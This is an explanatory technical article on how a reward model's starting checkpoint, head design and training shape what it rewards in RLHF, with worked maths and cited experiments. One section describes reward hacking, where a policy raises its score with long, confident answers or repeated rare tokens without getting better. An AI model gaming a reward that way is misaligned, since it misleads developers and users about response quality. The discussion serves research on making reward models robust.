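# How the Training a Reward Model Starts From Shapes What It Rewards

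## How a reward model is trained and where its weights start

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards qualities that people recognise easily but cannot write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. People read pairs of responses and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score higher. The method became widely known through ChatGPT in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of a longer series of stages that developers now run after a model's first, general training.

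Developers usually make a reward model by retraining an existing language model, so its initial weights are shaped by earlier training. These saved weights are called the starting checkpoint. If two teams train on the same human comparisons with the same code and settings, but use different starting checkpoints, do they get the same reward model?

Two reward models trained on the same preference data can still score responses noticeably differently. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models from a single developer, who used the same preference data for both but built one on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Neither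 answer is wrong, and one-word answers are a narrow test. But the shared preference data can't explain the difference, which probably comes from the weights each model started with.

### The stages before preference data

Developers usually save a model's weights after each stage of training, and every saved set is a possible starting checkpoint.

| Stage | What the model trains on | Starting checkpoint available afterwards |
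|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in very large amounts of text | A pretrained-only base model |
| Domain training (optional) | More text from one field, such as code or mathematics | A code or mathematics model |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Example responses to imitate | An SFT model |
| Preference tuning or reinforcement learning | Comparisons between responses, or rewards for answers that a program can check | A finished chat model |

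A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, such a model is given a question about the capital of France and continues with a question about the capital of Germany. SFT trains the model to follow the question-and-answer format, and the later stages adjust style and skill.

One pretraining run can lead to many possible starting points for a reward model. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B as both a base model and an "Instruct" model. The Allen Institute for AI trained the same base model with its own recipe, Tülu 3, and published the weights after SFT, after preference tuning and after reinforcement learning. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from all five checkpoints. They describe the SFT model as the standard starting point for a project's first reward model, though laboratories'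 choices vary. Some teams also add a stage before training on human comparisons, such as preference model pretraining, which uses large, cheap sets of comparisons.

Recent recipes have more branches. Lambert describes a pattern, first documented for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, in which developers run a shared SFT stage, train a separate specialist for each domain, and then distil the specialists into one model. NVIDIA used more than ten specialists for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Any of these specialists could serve as the starting point for a reward model, and each has a different training history.

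A Llama checkpoint and a Gemma checkpoint differ in pretraining data, vocabulary, size and later tuning, so comparing their reward models does not show which stage caused a difference. The five Llama 3.1 8B checkpoints at least share a pretraining run.

### The reward head

The last layer of a language model turns the model's internal state into one score for every token in its vocabulary. A reward model needs only one score for the whole response. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, removed that last layer from an SFT model and trained what was left to output a single number. The usual replacement is a reward head, a small linear layer applied to the internal state at the end of the response:

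$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y) + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $h$ the internal state at the last token, and $w$ and $b$ the new weights. In an 8-billion-parameter model whose internal state holds 4,096 numbers, the head adds 4,097 weights, about one in two million of the total. All the others come from the starting checkpoint, so the checkpoint also determines how the model computes $h$ when preference learning begins. Until training changes the layers below, the head can only combine what $h$ already contains.

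### Preference learning and the Bradley–Terry loss

The training data consist of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Labellers need not produce the pairs one at a time. Ouyang and colleagues showed them between four and nine responses to rank, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. (When the team shuffled those pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step.)

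The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Take scores of 2.0 and 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that people prefer the first response. The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

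$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)$$

The loss is about 0.20 if the labeller chose the first response and about 1.70 if they chose the second. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. The push is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice, so pairs the model already ranks correctly with high confidence hardly change the weights.

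Adding 10 to both scores, making them 12.0 and 10.5, leaves the gap at 1.5 and the probability at 0.82. The loss therefore doesn't determine the zero point of the scale, and it stays the same even if a different constant is added for each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point before reinforcement learning by shifting the scores so that responses written by their labellers averaged 0. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a raw score of 7 from one team's reward model can't be compared with a 3 from another's, and researchers who compare reward models use score gaps or ranks. Doubling the original scores to 4.0 and 1.0 keeps their order but raises the probability to 0.95, so the spread of the scores reflects how confident the model is.

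### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and reward hacking

The simplest use of a finished reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change any weights. A language model generates $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning does change them. The language model in training, known as the policy, generates a response, receives the score as its reward, and shifts its weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Most developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model the policy started as:

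$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the policy gives the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the original model gives it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the original model.

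The penalty is needed because the score only approximates human judgement, and a strong optimiser finds responses where the two differ. This leads to reward hacking, in which the policy's responses score higher without being better. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Typically, the reward keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, peaks and then falls. Reinforcement learning usually moves a policy further from its starting point than best-of-n does, which gives it more opportunity to find faults in the reward model. Some of these faults may come from the preference data and others from the reward model's starting checkpoint.

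### Calibration, inherited bias and robustness

If the two teams' reward models differ, they may differ in several ways, and each needs its own measurement.

Calibration is agreement between the probability a reward model gives to a preference and how often that preference holds. If the score gaps on a thousand pairs each imply 0.8, people should favour the higher-scoring response in about 800 of them. A reliability curve checks this across the whole range. The researcher sorts held-out pairs into bins by predicted probability and plots, for each bin, the share in which people did choose the higher-scoring response. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and points below it indicate over-confidence. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, plotted accuracy against the score gap itself,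 so that their line of perfect calibration is the Bradley–Terry curve. Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the plot into one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{observed}_b - \text{predicted}_b \right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of pairs in bin $b$ and $N$ the total. Say that 600 pairs have predictions near 0.9 but people agree with only 80% of them, while 400 pairs have predictions near 0.6 and people agree with 60%. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06. That figure does not reveal the direction of the error, and it moves somewhat with the choice of bins, so the curve is worth having as well. Human disagreement also limits how confident a good reward model can be. The labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a model that put 0.99 on most of their pairs would almost certainly be over-confident.

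An inherited bias is a systematic leaning that comes from the starting checkpoint and not from the preference data. The basic way to measure it is to compare scores for items that differ in only one feature. Bai and colleagues filled in the sentence "The [occupation] is a [gendered term]" with 76 occupations and 12 matched pairs of terms, such as "mother" and "father". They checked whether scores differed more between genders than between terms for the same gender. The differences within a gender were at least as large, so they concluded that the reward models showed no substantial gender bias.

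If they had found one, the test could not have shown where it came from. To find the source, researchers have to repeat the measurement on reward models trained with the same preference data and settings but from different starting checkpoints. Christian and colleagues did this with words for love, friendship, success and similar ideas. They compared the words' ranks because the models' raw scores have no common scale.

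Robustness is how well the scores hold up on inputs unlike the preference data. One way to measure it is to test accuracy on data that differs from the training data. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained on four groups' preferences and tested on the fifth's. This was a mild shift, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training set to 69.6% for the held-out group.

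Optimisation is a harsher test, because it produces responses selected for their high scores. Ideally, people would judge the results, but that is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also tried a quicker check. They split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimised a policy against the first and scored it with the second. The two sets of scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave the policy higher scores than the second did. Bai and colleagues caution that both models may share failures. In particular, two reward models that start from the same checkpoint would share any fault that came from it, and the split would not reveal that fault.

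### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

A well-calibrated reward model might order 90 of 100 held-out pairs correctly. Multiplying all its scores by five would leave that accuracy unchanged, but a gap of 1.5 between two scores would become 7.5, and the predicted probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred would rise from 0.82 to more than 0.999, ruining the calibration. The model might also always score "Freedom" above "Love". If none of the 100 pairs depends on that choice, this bias doesn't affect accuracy, and another model with the opposite bias can also get 90 right. Or the model might add a little to the score for every extra paragraph. If longer answers were mostly better in the test set, this bonus even improves accuracy, but it stops helping once a policy learns to raise its score by padding its answers.

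Bai and colleagues' reward model reached 86% on a set of comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but it scored the wrong response much higher in a few of them. In the worst case, a user wants help understanding US presidential elections. One response admits to not knowing the answer, and the other gives a fluent explanation with false details, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538; a candidate needs 270 to win). The second response scored much higher. This may be because people wrote both responses, while the training data contained only text from models.

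RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, measures how often a model scores a chosen response above a rejected one. This measure depends only on which score is higher, so it does not measure calibration. It also requires pairs with a defensible right answer, whereas a model's leaning toward certain values is easiest to see when there is no right answer. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading models from the RewardBench rankings and still found consistent differences in values between those built on Llama and Gemma.

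RewardBench 2 fixes part of this. In most of its categories, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones. The Ties category covers questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. In that category, a model earns credit if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and also if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

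Reward models with higher benchmark accuracy tend to produce better best-of-n results. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and performance when each model picked from 16 responses. Benchmark scores were a less reliable guide to reinforcement learning results. The starting policy, the Tülu 3 SFT model, averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tasks. Of the 17 reward models they tried, the one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the policy's average only to 54.5. Another, with a benchmark score of 49.8, raised it to 60.2. The lower-scoring reward model had started from the same checkpoint as the policy, and the higher-scoring one from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

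## Why the starting weights can survive preference learning

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the score gaps for the pairs in the training data. Two reward models that give those pairs the same gaps have the same loss, even if they score everything else differently. A network with billions of weights can fit tens of thousands of comparisons in many ways, and the fit it reaches depends on the starting weights and how the optimiser moved them.

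### Two features that always agree

Suppose that a reward model can use only two features of a response: its accuracy, $a$, and its length, $b$. In every training pair, one response is both one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other. The reward is

$$r = w_1 s_1 a + w_2 s_2 b$$

The starting checkpoint determines $s_1$ and $s_2$, the sizes of the accuracy and length features in the internal state that the reward head reads. In this example they stay fixed, and preference learning changes only $w_1$ and $w_2$, which start at zero. The score depends on the products $w_1 s_1$ and $w_2 s_2$, which are the effective weights on accuracy and length.

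Gradient descent moves $w_1$ in proportion to $s_1$, because $s_1$ determines how much $w_1$ affects the score. The score then multiplies $w_1$ by $s_1$, so the effective weight on accuracy grows in proportion to $s_1^2$. Likewise, the effective weight on length grows in proportion to $s_2^2$. A feature that is twice as large in the checkpoint therefore ends up with four times the effective weight.

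If labellers pick the longer, more accurate response 99.3% of the time, the loss is lowest when the two effective weights add up to 5. Two checkpoints with opposite sizes then give these reward models:

| $(s_1, s_2)$ | Effective weights on $a$ and $b$ | Probability for a training pair (+1 $a$, +1 $b$) | Probability for a new pair (+1 $a$, −1 $b$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4 and 1 | 0.993 | 0.95 |
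| (1, 2) | 1 and 4 | 0.993 | 0.05 |

The models make identical predictions on the training pairs and on any held-out pairs of the same kind, so their accuracy and calibration are the same there. But when a short, accurate answer is paired with a long, less accurate one, the two models rank the answers in opposite orders, both with high confidence.

More pairs of the same kind never remove the difference, because each one raises the effective weights in the same 4:1 or 1:4 ratio. If the labellers were unanimous, more pairs would widen the difference, because the total would keep growing. At a total of 10, the probabilities for the new pair would be 0.998 and 0.002.

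Training on pairs that separate accuracy from length removes the influence of the starting weights. If the training data also include short, accurate answers paired with long, less accurate ones, and people choose the accurate answer 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when the effective weights add up to 5 and the accuracy weight exceeds the length weight by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The only weights that meet both conditions are 2.70 for accuracy and 2.30 for length, and gradient descent reaches them from either checkpoint if it runs for long enough.

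This example is extreme, because real preference data contain pairs that separate accuracy from length. But a language model has so many features that no dataset separates them all. Real models also diverge this way when only their pretraining random seeds differ.

### The kernel view of fine-tuning

The example trains two weights and leaves the rest of the network alone, while developers usually train the whole network. A piece of theory called the neural tangent kernel extends the same reasoning to that case, under some conditions. For a model with output $f$ and starting weights $\theta_0$, the kernel compares two inputs:

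$$K(x, x') = \langle \nabla f(x; \theta_0), \nabla f(x'; \theta_0) \rangle$$

Each gradient lists how much the output would change if each weight moved slightly. The kernel is large and positive when the weight changes that raise the output for $x'$ also raise it for $x$. A small training step on $x'$ changes the output for $x$ by an amount proportional to $K(x, x')$. In the two-feature example, the kernel between a training pair and the new pair is $s_1^2 - s_2^2$, which is 3 for one checkpoint and −3 for the other.

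*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) studies when this picture holds for language models. The picture requires the output to change almost linearly with the weights, and the gradients to stay roughly as they were before fine-tuning. If both conditions hold, the starting checkpoint determines which inputs count as similar, and the training data supply only the labels.

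They proved that fine-tuning behaves this way when the network is very wide, a prompt turns the new task into a fill-in-the-blank problem, and the pretrained model can already nearly solve that problem. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Eight of the tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour. The other six included tasks with awkward prompts, such as a question-classification task whose prompt was only a colon.

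The theorem does not cover the usual reward model. The model's new, randomly initialised head gives wrong answers at first, however good the network below it is, and Malladi and colleagues note that this breaks their condition. A reward model probably comes closer to meeting the condition if its score is the probability that a language model answers "Yes" when prompted to say whether a response is good. Reward models also train on far more than a few dozen examples per class, so their gradients have more opportunity to change.

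The checkpoint's influence also depends on the optimiser. Most developers use Adam, which rescales the gradient for each weight. Early in training, its updates depend roughly on the sign of each gradient and not its size. In the two-feature example, $w_1$ and $w_2$ would then grow at the same rate, and the effective weights would be proportional to $s$ instead of $s^2$. With the same total of 5, the effective weights would be 3.33 and 1.67, and the probabilities for the new pair would be 0.84 and 0.16, so the checkpoint would still have an influence, but a weaker one. No kernel describes Adam in later training with large batches, so the theory does not show how much of that influence remains at the end of a long run.

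### How easily a feature can be extracted

In a real model, the nearest thing to $s$ is extractability, or how easily a simple classifier can decode a feature from the internal state after pretraining. Classifiers can decode a good deal of grammar from pretrained language models, yet the same models often rely on crude shortcuts after fine-tuning. To explain this, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) argue in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that a feature's extractability after pretraining and the evidence for it in the fine-tuning data predict whether a fine-tuned model uses it. A model can still learn to use a feature that is hard to extract, but it needs more examples that distinguish that feature from an easier one.

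In an experiment close to the two-feature example, *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa models on sentences that fitted both a grammatical rule and a surface rule, after checking that the models represented both features. Pretraining determined which rule a model then used. Models learned to represent useful features early in pretraining but needed much more data to prefer the grammatical ones. Two checkpoints can therefore represent the same features and still generalise differently from the same examples.

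The quality of the labels also affects how much the starting weights matter. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), researchers trained classifiers on top of small networks that had already learned an easy feature and a hard one. Both features predicted the new label equally well. When both were weak predictors, the classifiers used them about equally, but when both were strong, the classifiers relied heavily on the easy one. A likely reason is that strong predictors seldom disagree. Two independent features that are each right 60% of the time disagree in 48% of examples, but if each is right 95% of the time, they disagree in fewer than 10%. For reward models, this would mean that the starting checkpoint has more influence when the better response in each pair is better in every respect than when the data is messier.

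Extractability is harder to define than $s$. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) discusses a closely related idea, availability, and notes that it has no agreed mathematical definition. Some researchers equate it with what a linear classifier can decode before training, others with what a model with few parameters can learn. Extractability also changes during training. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that training suppresses features that the current task does not use, even some that predict the label perfectly, though they often remain partly decodable. Every stage before preference learning can therefore change which features are easy to extract. The reinforcement learning that follows preference learning may also favor extractable features, since *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar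 tendency there.

### Feature distortion and the new head

When developers train the reward head and the network together, the network's features change unevenly. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed why this happens in a simple linear network in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

Suppose an input has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$. The pretrained network computes one feature, $0.71x_1 + 0.71x_2$, and a head multiplies it by a single weight. A head weight of 1.41 would give the right answer for every input, but $x_2$ is zero in all the training examples. If gradient descent trains only the head, starting from zero, the head weight reaches 1.41. If it trains the head and the feature together, the feature's coefficient on $x_1$ rises to 1.13 as the head weight grows. The head weight stops at 0.88,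 since 0.88 × 1.13 already fits the training data. The coefficient on $x_2$ stays at 0.71 because no training example involves $x_2$. The finished model computes $x_1 + 0.62x_2$, which fits the training data but gives $x_2$ a weight that is 38% too low.

Here the inherited feature survives on exactly those inputs that the training data don't cover, but the new head no longer fits it. Kumar and colleagues proved that when the features are good and the head is poorly initialised, some error of this kind is present throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early does not avoid it. Their proof assumes a two-layer linear network, squared loss, infinitesimal steps and test inputs that lie partly outside the span of the training inputs. A reward model is a deep, non-linear network with a different loss, so the same error may occur there, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

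They also tested the idea on image classifiers. On familiar kinds of images, training the whole network averaged 85.1% accuracy across their datasets, against 82.9% for training only the head. On ten sets of unfamiliar images, the order reversed, with 59.3% for the whole network and 66.2% for the head alone. The exceptions were two test sets that closely imitated the training images. Training the head first and then the whole network did best on both familiar and unfamiliar images, with 85.7% and 68.9%. When full training begins with a head that already works, the features need to change less, and in one dataset they moved about a twentieth as far.

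In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in reward models. They trained on Unified-Feedback, a large preference dataset, then tested on held-out pairs from it and on two unfamiliar datasets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. The table shows accuracy in per cent, including results for their proposed remedy, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM).

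| Training pairs | What they trained | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Head only | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Head and network | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Head only | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Head and network | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Head only | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
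| 400,000 | Head and network | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, training the network and the head instead of the head alone lowered the HHH-Alignment score by 3.7 points and made no real difference on MT-Bench. With 40,000 or more pairs, it improved results on every test, so this simple kind of distortion seems to be a problem for small preference datasets. With the network frozen, going from 8,000 to 400,000 pairs hardly improved results, which suggests that the checkpoint's features were not good enough by themselves.

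### The Generalizable Reward Model

Yang and colleagues keep the language head, the layer that predicts the next token, alongside the new reward head, so that both read the same internal state, and train them together:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The second is a text-generation loss on the language head, which helps keep the reward loss from changing the internal state too much. Of the three versions of the text loss tested, the most reliable was also the simplest, which raises the probability of the chosen responses much as SFT does. A small weight on the text loss is enough, and $\alpha$ is 0.01 by default. The method needs no extra data and no second reward model.

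The gains were largest when preference data were scarce. On RewardBench, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 40,000 pairs, the average rose from 68.2 to 78.3 for the version with a linear head. With 400,000 pairs, it rose from 76.3 to 79.5. The reward models were also more robust to optimisation. In best-of-n sampling with the 7-billion-parameter reward models, responses chosen by GRM gained about 1.5 points on a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. The gold model was trained on the same preference collection, so it could share some of their faults. Yang and colleagues did not test models above 10 billion parameters.

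GRM keeps more of what the checkpoint learned. That should help when the checkpoint's features are useful, but the text loss does not distinguish useful features from unwanted biases. In the two-feature example, the text loss would help keep both accuracy and length readable but would not change which of them the head relies on. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy and resistance to over-optimisation, so their results do not show whether GRM weakens, preserves or strengthens inherited biases.

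### Reward heads and implicit reward models

A reward model does not strictly need a new head. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses the model's own probabilities as a score:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before preference training. A reward model defined this way is implicit, and one with a reward head is explicit. Even when both start from the same checkpoint and train on the same pairs with the same loss, the implicit kind usually ranks unseen responses less accurately. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced much of this gap to how each kind generalises from one response to another.

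Suppose that the internal states stay fixed and only the last layer trains. After one step on a pair with chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, an explicit reward model's score for a new response $\bar{y}$ to a prompt $\bar{x}$ changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) \propto \langle h(\bar{x}, \bar{y}),\; h(x, y^+) - h(x, y^-) \rangle$$

The new response's score rises if its internal state is closer in direction to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. The words affect the score only through that state. An implicit reward model's score also depends on whether the responses share particular tokens, so the training step can lower the score of a new response that means the same as the chosen one but uses different words.

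Razin and colleagues proved an extreme version of this for one-token responses, assuming fixed internal states and training data that both kinds of model can fit perfectly. An implicit reward model gets exactly 50% on pairs of tokens absent from training, because the difference in reward between two such tokens stays at its initial value of zero. For an explicit reward model, the result depends on the direction in the space of internal states that separates chosen from rejected training responses by the widest margin. The model eventually ranks correctly every pair that this direction ranks correctly. In the two-feature example, the direction has effective weights in the ratio 4:1 or 1:4. The result holds for any initial values of the reward head, so the head's random start stops mattering after enough training, while the checkpoint's internal states continue to matter.

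Real responses are longer and real training changes the internal states, so Razin and colleagues also ran experiments in which training could update every weight. In the most controlled experiment, the models learned to score four hand-written expressions of agreement above four expressions of disagreement. Both the explicit and the implicit models ranked these perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit models were about 2% accurate. That is far below chance, so training had pushed the paraphrases' scores in the wrong direction.

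On ordinary chat data the differences were smaller and did not all favour the reward head. Averaged over six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the explicit models reached 75.2% on familiar data and the implicit ones 64.6%. When the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, the figures were 66.5% and 60.2%. But on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both, the implicit models did better, at 72.0% against 62.1%. The theory explains why the implicit models are weaker with new wording, but Razin and colleagues do not explain why these models do better on new subjects.

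In a task of finding a route that visits every point of a network once, implicit reward models recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time but could not produce any. This rules out one popular explanation, that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers before it can recognise them.

The checkpoint's influence also makes explicit reward models useful. A few thousand comparisons can teach a model to score responses with new wording only because the checkpoint already represents responses with similar meanings similarly. If it also represents confident answers similarly to correct ones, a model trained to reward correct answers will reward confident ones for the same reason.

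### The reward function latent in a language model

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that a language model contains a reward function before it has seen any preference data. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, which is a way to infer a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. One version uses a function $Q$ that gives each possible action a long-run value. It assumes that the expert chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where the constant $\alpha$ sets how random the choices are, and finds the $Q$ that makes the expert's recorded actions as likely as possible. A language model uses the same formula to turn its logits, the raw scores for each possible next token, into probabilities, and pretraining makes the recorded text as likely as possible. The two problems are identical, so the logits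 are a valid $Q$.

A standard formula then converts $Q$ into a reward for each token. When these rewards are added up over a whole response, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

$$r(x, y) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

The term $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, leaving only each response's log-probability. With $\alpha$ set to 1, if the language model is four times as likely to produce one response as the other, the more likely response gets a preference probability of 0.8.

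The algebra is sound, and *LC-ERD* (2026) builds on the same identity. Whether the result should be called a reward depends on how people wrote the training text. Li and colleagues prove that the latent reward gives preferences close to the true ones if the writers chose their words almost optimally for the true reward, with some randomness. This assumption is plausible for carefully written SFT examples but much less so for web text, where a common misconception can be more probable than the correct answer. Even with ideal writers, many reward functions would produce the same text, so the method can recover comparisons between responses but not the true reward.

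The guarantee is also loose for long responses. The error in the preference probability is at most $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$, where $H$ is the response length in tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any token's log-probability. With $H = 500$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 1$, the bound is 2.5, which is no constraint because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Better support comes from experiments, where Li and colleagues report that their latent reward can outperform reward models trained on human-labelled preferences.

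Developers build an ordinary reward model by replacing the language head with a new head that starts with no link to the logits, so the model does not inherit this latent reward directly. It does keep the internal states that produced the logits. A single linear layer could already read any feature that strongly affected the next token, so the reward head can easily learn to read it too. But the head reads only the state after the last token, while the latent reward is a sum over every token in the response, so the algebra alone cannot show how much of it carries over. Christian and colleagues approach that question by treating the difference between two language models' log-probabilities as a reward.

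## Experiments with intermediate training on classifiers

The theory explains how a starting checkpoint can affect what a model learns from later data, but not how often this happens or how large the effect is. Researchers first measured both systematically between 2018 and 2022, using text classifiers. They trained a pretrained language model on one labelled task, fine-tuned it on a second, and compared it with a copy fine-tuned only on the second.

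The first task is called the intermediate task and the second the target task. Transfer is positive if the extra stage raises the target score and negative if it lowers it. The language models in these experiments, such as BERT and RoBERTa, were small by current standards, with roughly 100 million to 550 million parameters. A few tasks come up repeatedly:

| Task | What the model has to decide | Training examples |
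|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 393,000 |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 2,500 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, as a number | 7,000 |
| Cosmos QA | Which answer about causes or effects fits a blog passage | 26,000 |
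| SocialIQA | Which answer about people's feelings or behaviour fits an everyday situation | 33,000 |

### The STILTs experiments

Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, tried intermediate training on three language models, BERT, the first GPT and ELMo. Three of their four intermediate tasks used existing datasets, namely MNLI, QQP and SNLI, which resembles MNLI. For the fourth, they swapped words in half of 600,000 sentences from books and trained the models to spot the altered sentences. Between stages they replaced the output layer with a new, randomly initialized one, much as developers do when they turn a language model into a reward model.

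With intermediate training, the average score on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, rose from 80.4 to 81.8 for BERT, from 74.1 to 76.9 for GPT and from 62.2 to 65.9 for ELMo. These gains reflect a good choice of intermediate task, since the researchers used held-out data to pick the best one, or none at all, for each target task.

Individual results varied much more. MNLI training raised BERT's accuracy on the closely related RTE from 70.0% to 83.4%, but lowered its CoLA score from 62.1 to 59.8. Training on the swapped-word task lowered BERT's CoLA score more, to 52.4, but raised ELMo's from 15.6 to 27.3. An intermediate task can therefore help one checkpoint and harm another on the same target task.

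The swapped-word task also helped GPT on average. Phang and colleagues suggest this is because a GPT classifier reads the internal state at the last token, which pretraining never used for classification. Almost any classification task might then train the model to gather information about the whole text at that token. BERT's pretraining already included a classification task, so it had less to gain. Most reward models are closer to GPT in this respect, since the reward head reads the last token of a model trained to predict text.

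The extra stage also made training more reliable. Fine-tuning the larger BERT on a small dataset sometimes fails, leaving a model that does little better than chance. With 5,000 examples of film-review sentiment, five of 20 runs failed this way, but only one did after MNLI training.

Training on MNLI and RTE together also improved GPT's RTE score, but by less than training on MNLI first. GPT scored 54.2% on RTE without MNLI, 68.6% when it trained on the two together and 70.4% when it trained on MNLI first.

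### Which intermediate tasks help

Two larger studies in 2020 investigated what makes a good intermediate task. *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues, 2020) used RoBERTa, a stronger model than BERT. It paired 11 intermediate tasks with 10 target tasks and ran each of the 110 pairs three times.

Only five of the 11 intermediate tasks raised the average target score, which was 78.2 without intermediate training. Cosmos QA raised it the most, by 2.6 points, while MNLI raised it by only 0.7. QQP lowered the average by 7.1 points, SocialIQA by 7.9 and a grammatical tagging task by 9.9. Tasks that require reasoning about everyday events tended to help, but SocialIQA, which also requires it, was among the worst. The amount of intermediate data made no consistent difference.

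Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020) viewed the extra stage more favourably in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*. They tested 33 tasks on the smaller BERT, 11 each in classification, question answering and word labelling, using more than 3,000 combinations of tasks and dataset sizes. When both tasks had all their data and came from the same group, the best intermediate task raised the target score by an average of 5.4% of its original value. When the target task had only 1,000 examples, the gain was 47.0%.

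Part of the contrast between the studies comes from what they averaged. Vu and colleagues averaged the results from the best intermediate task for each target, which leaves out the harmful tasks. Picking the best result also makes some noise look like a gain. Suppose ten intermediate tasks make no real difference, but chance moves each score by about one point. The best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than the control. An effect of this size is far too small to explain a 47% gain, but it could explain the average gain of 0.5% for word labelling with full data.

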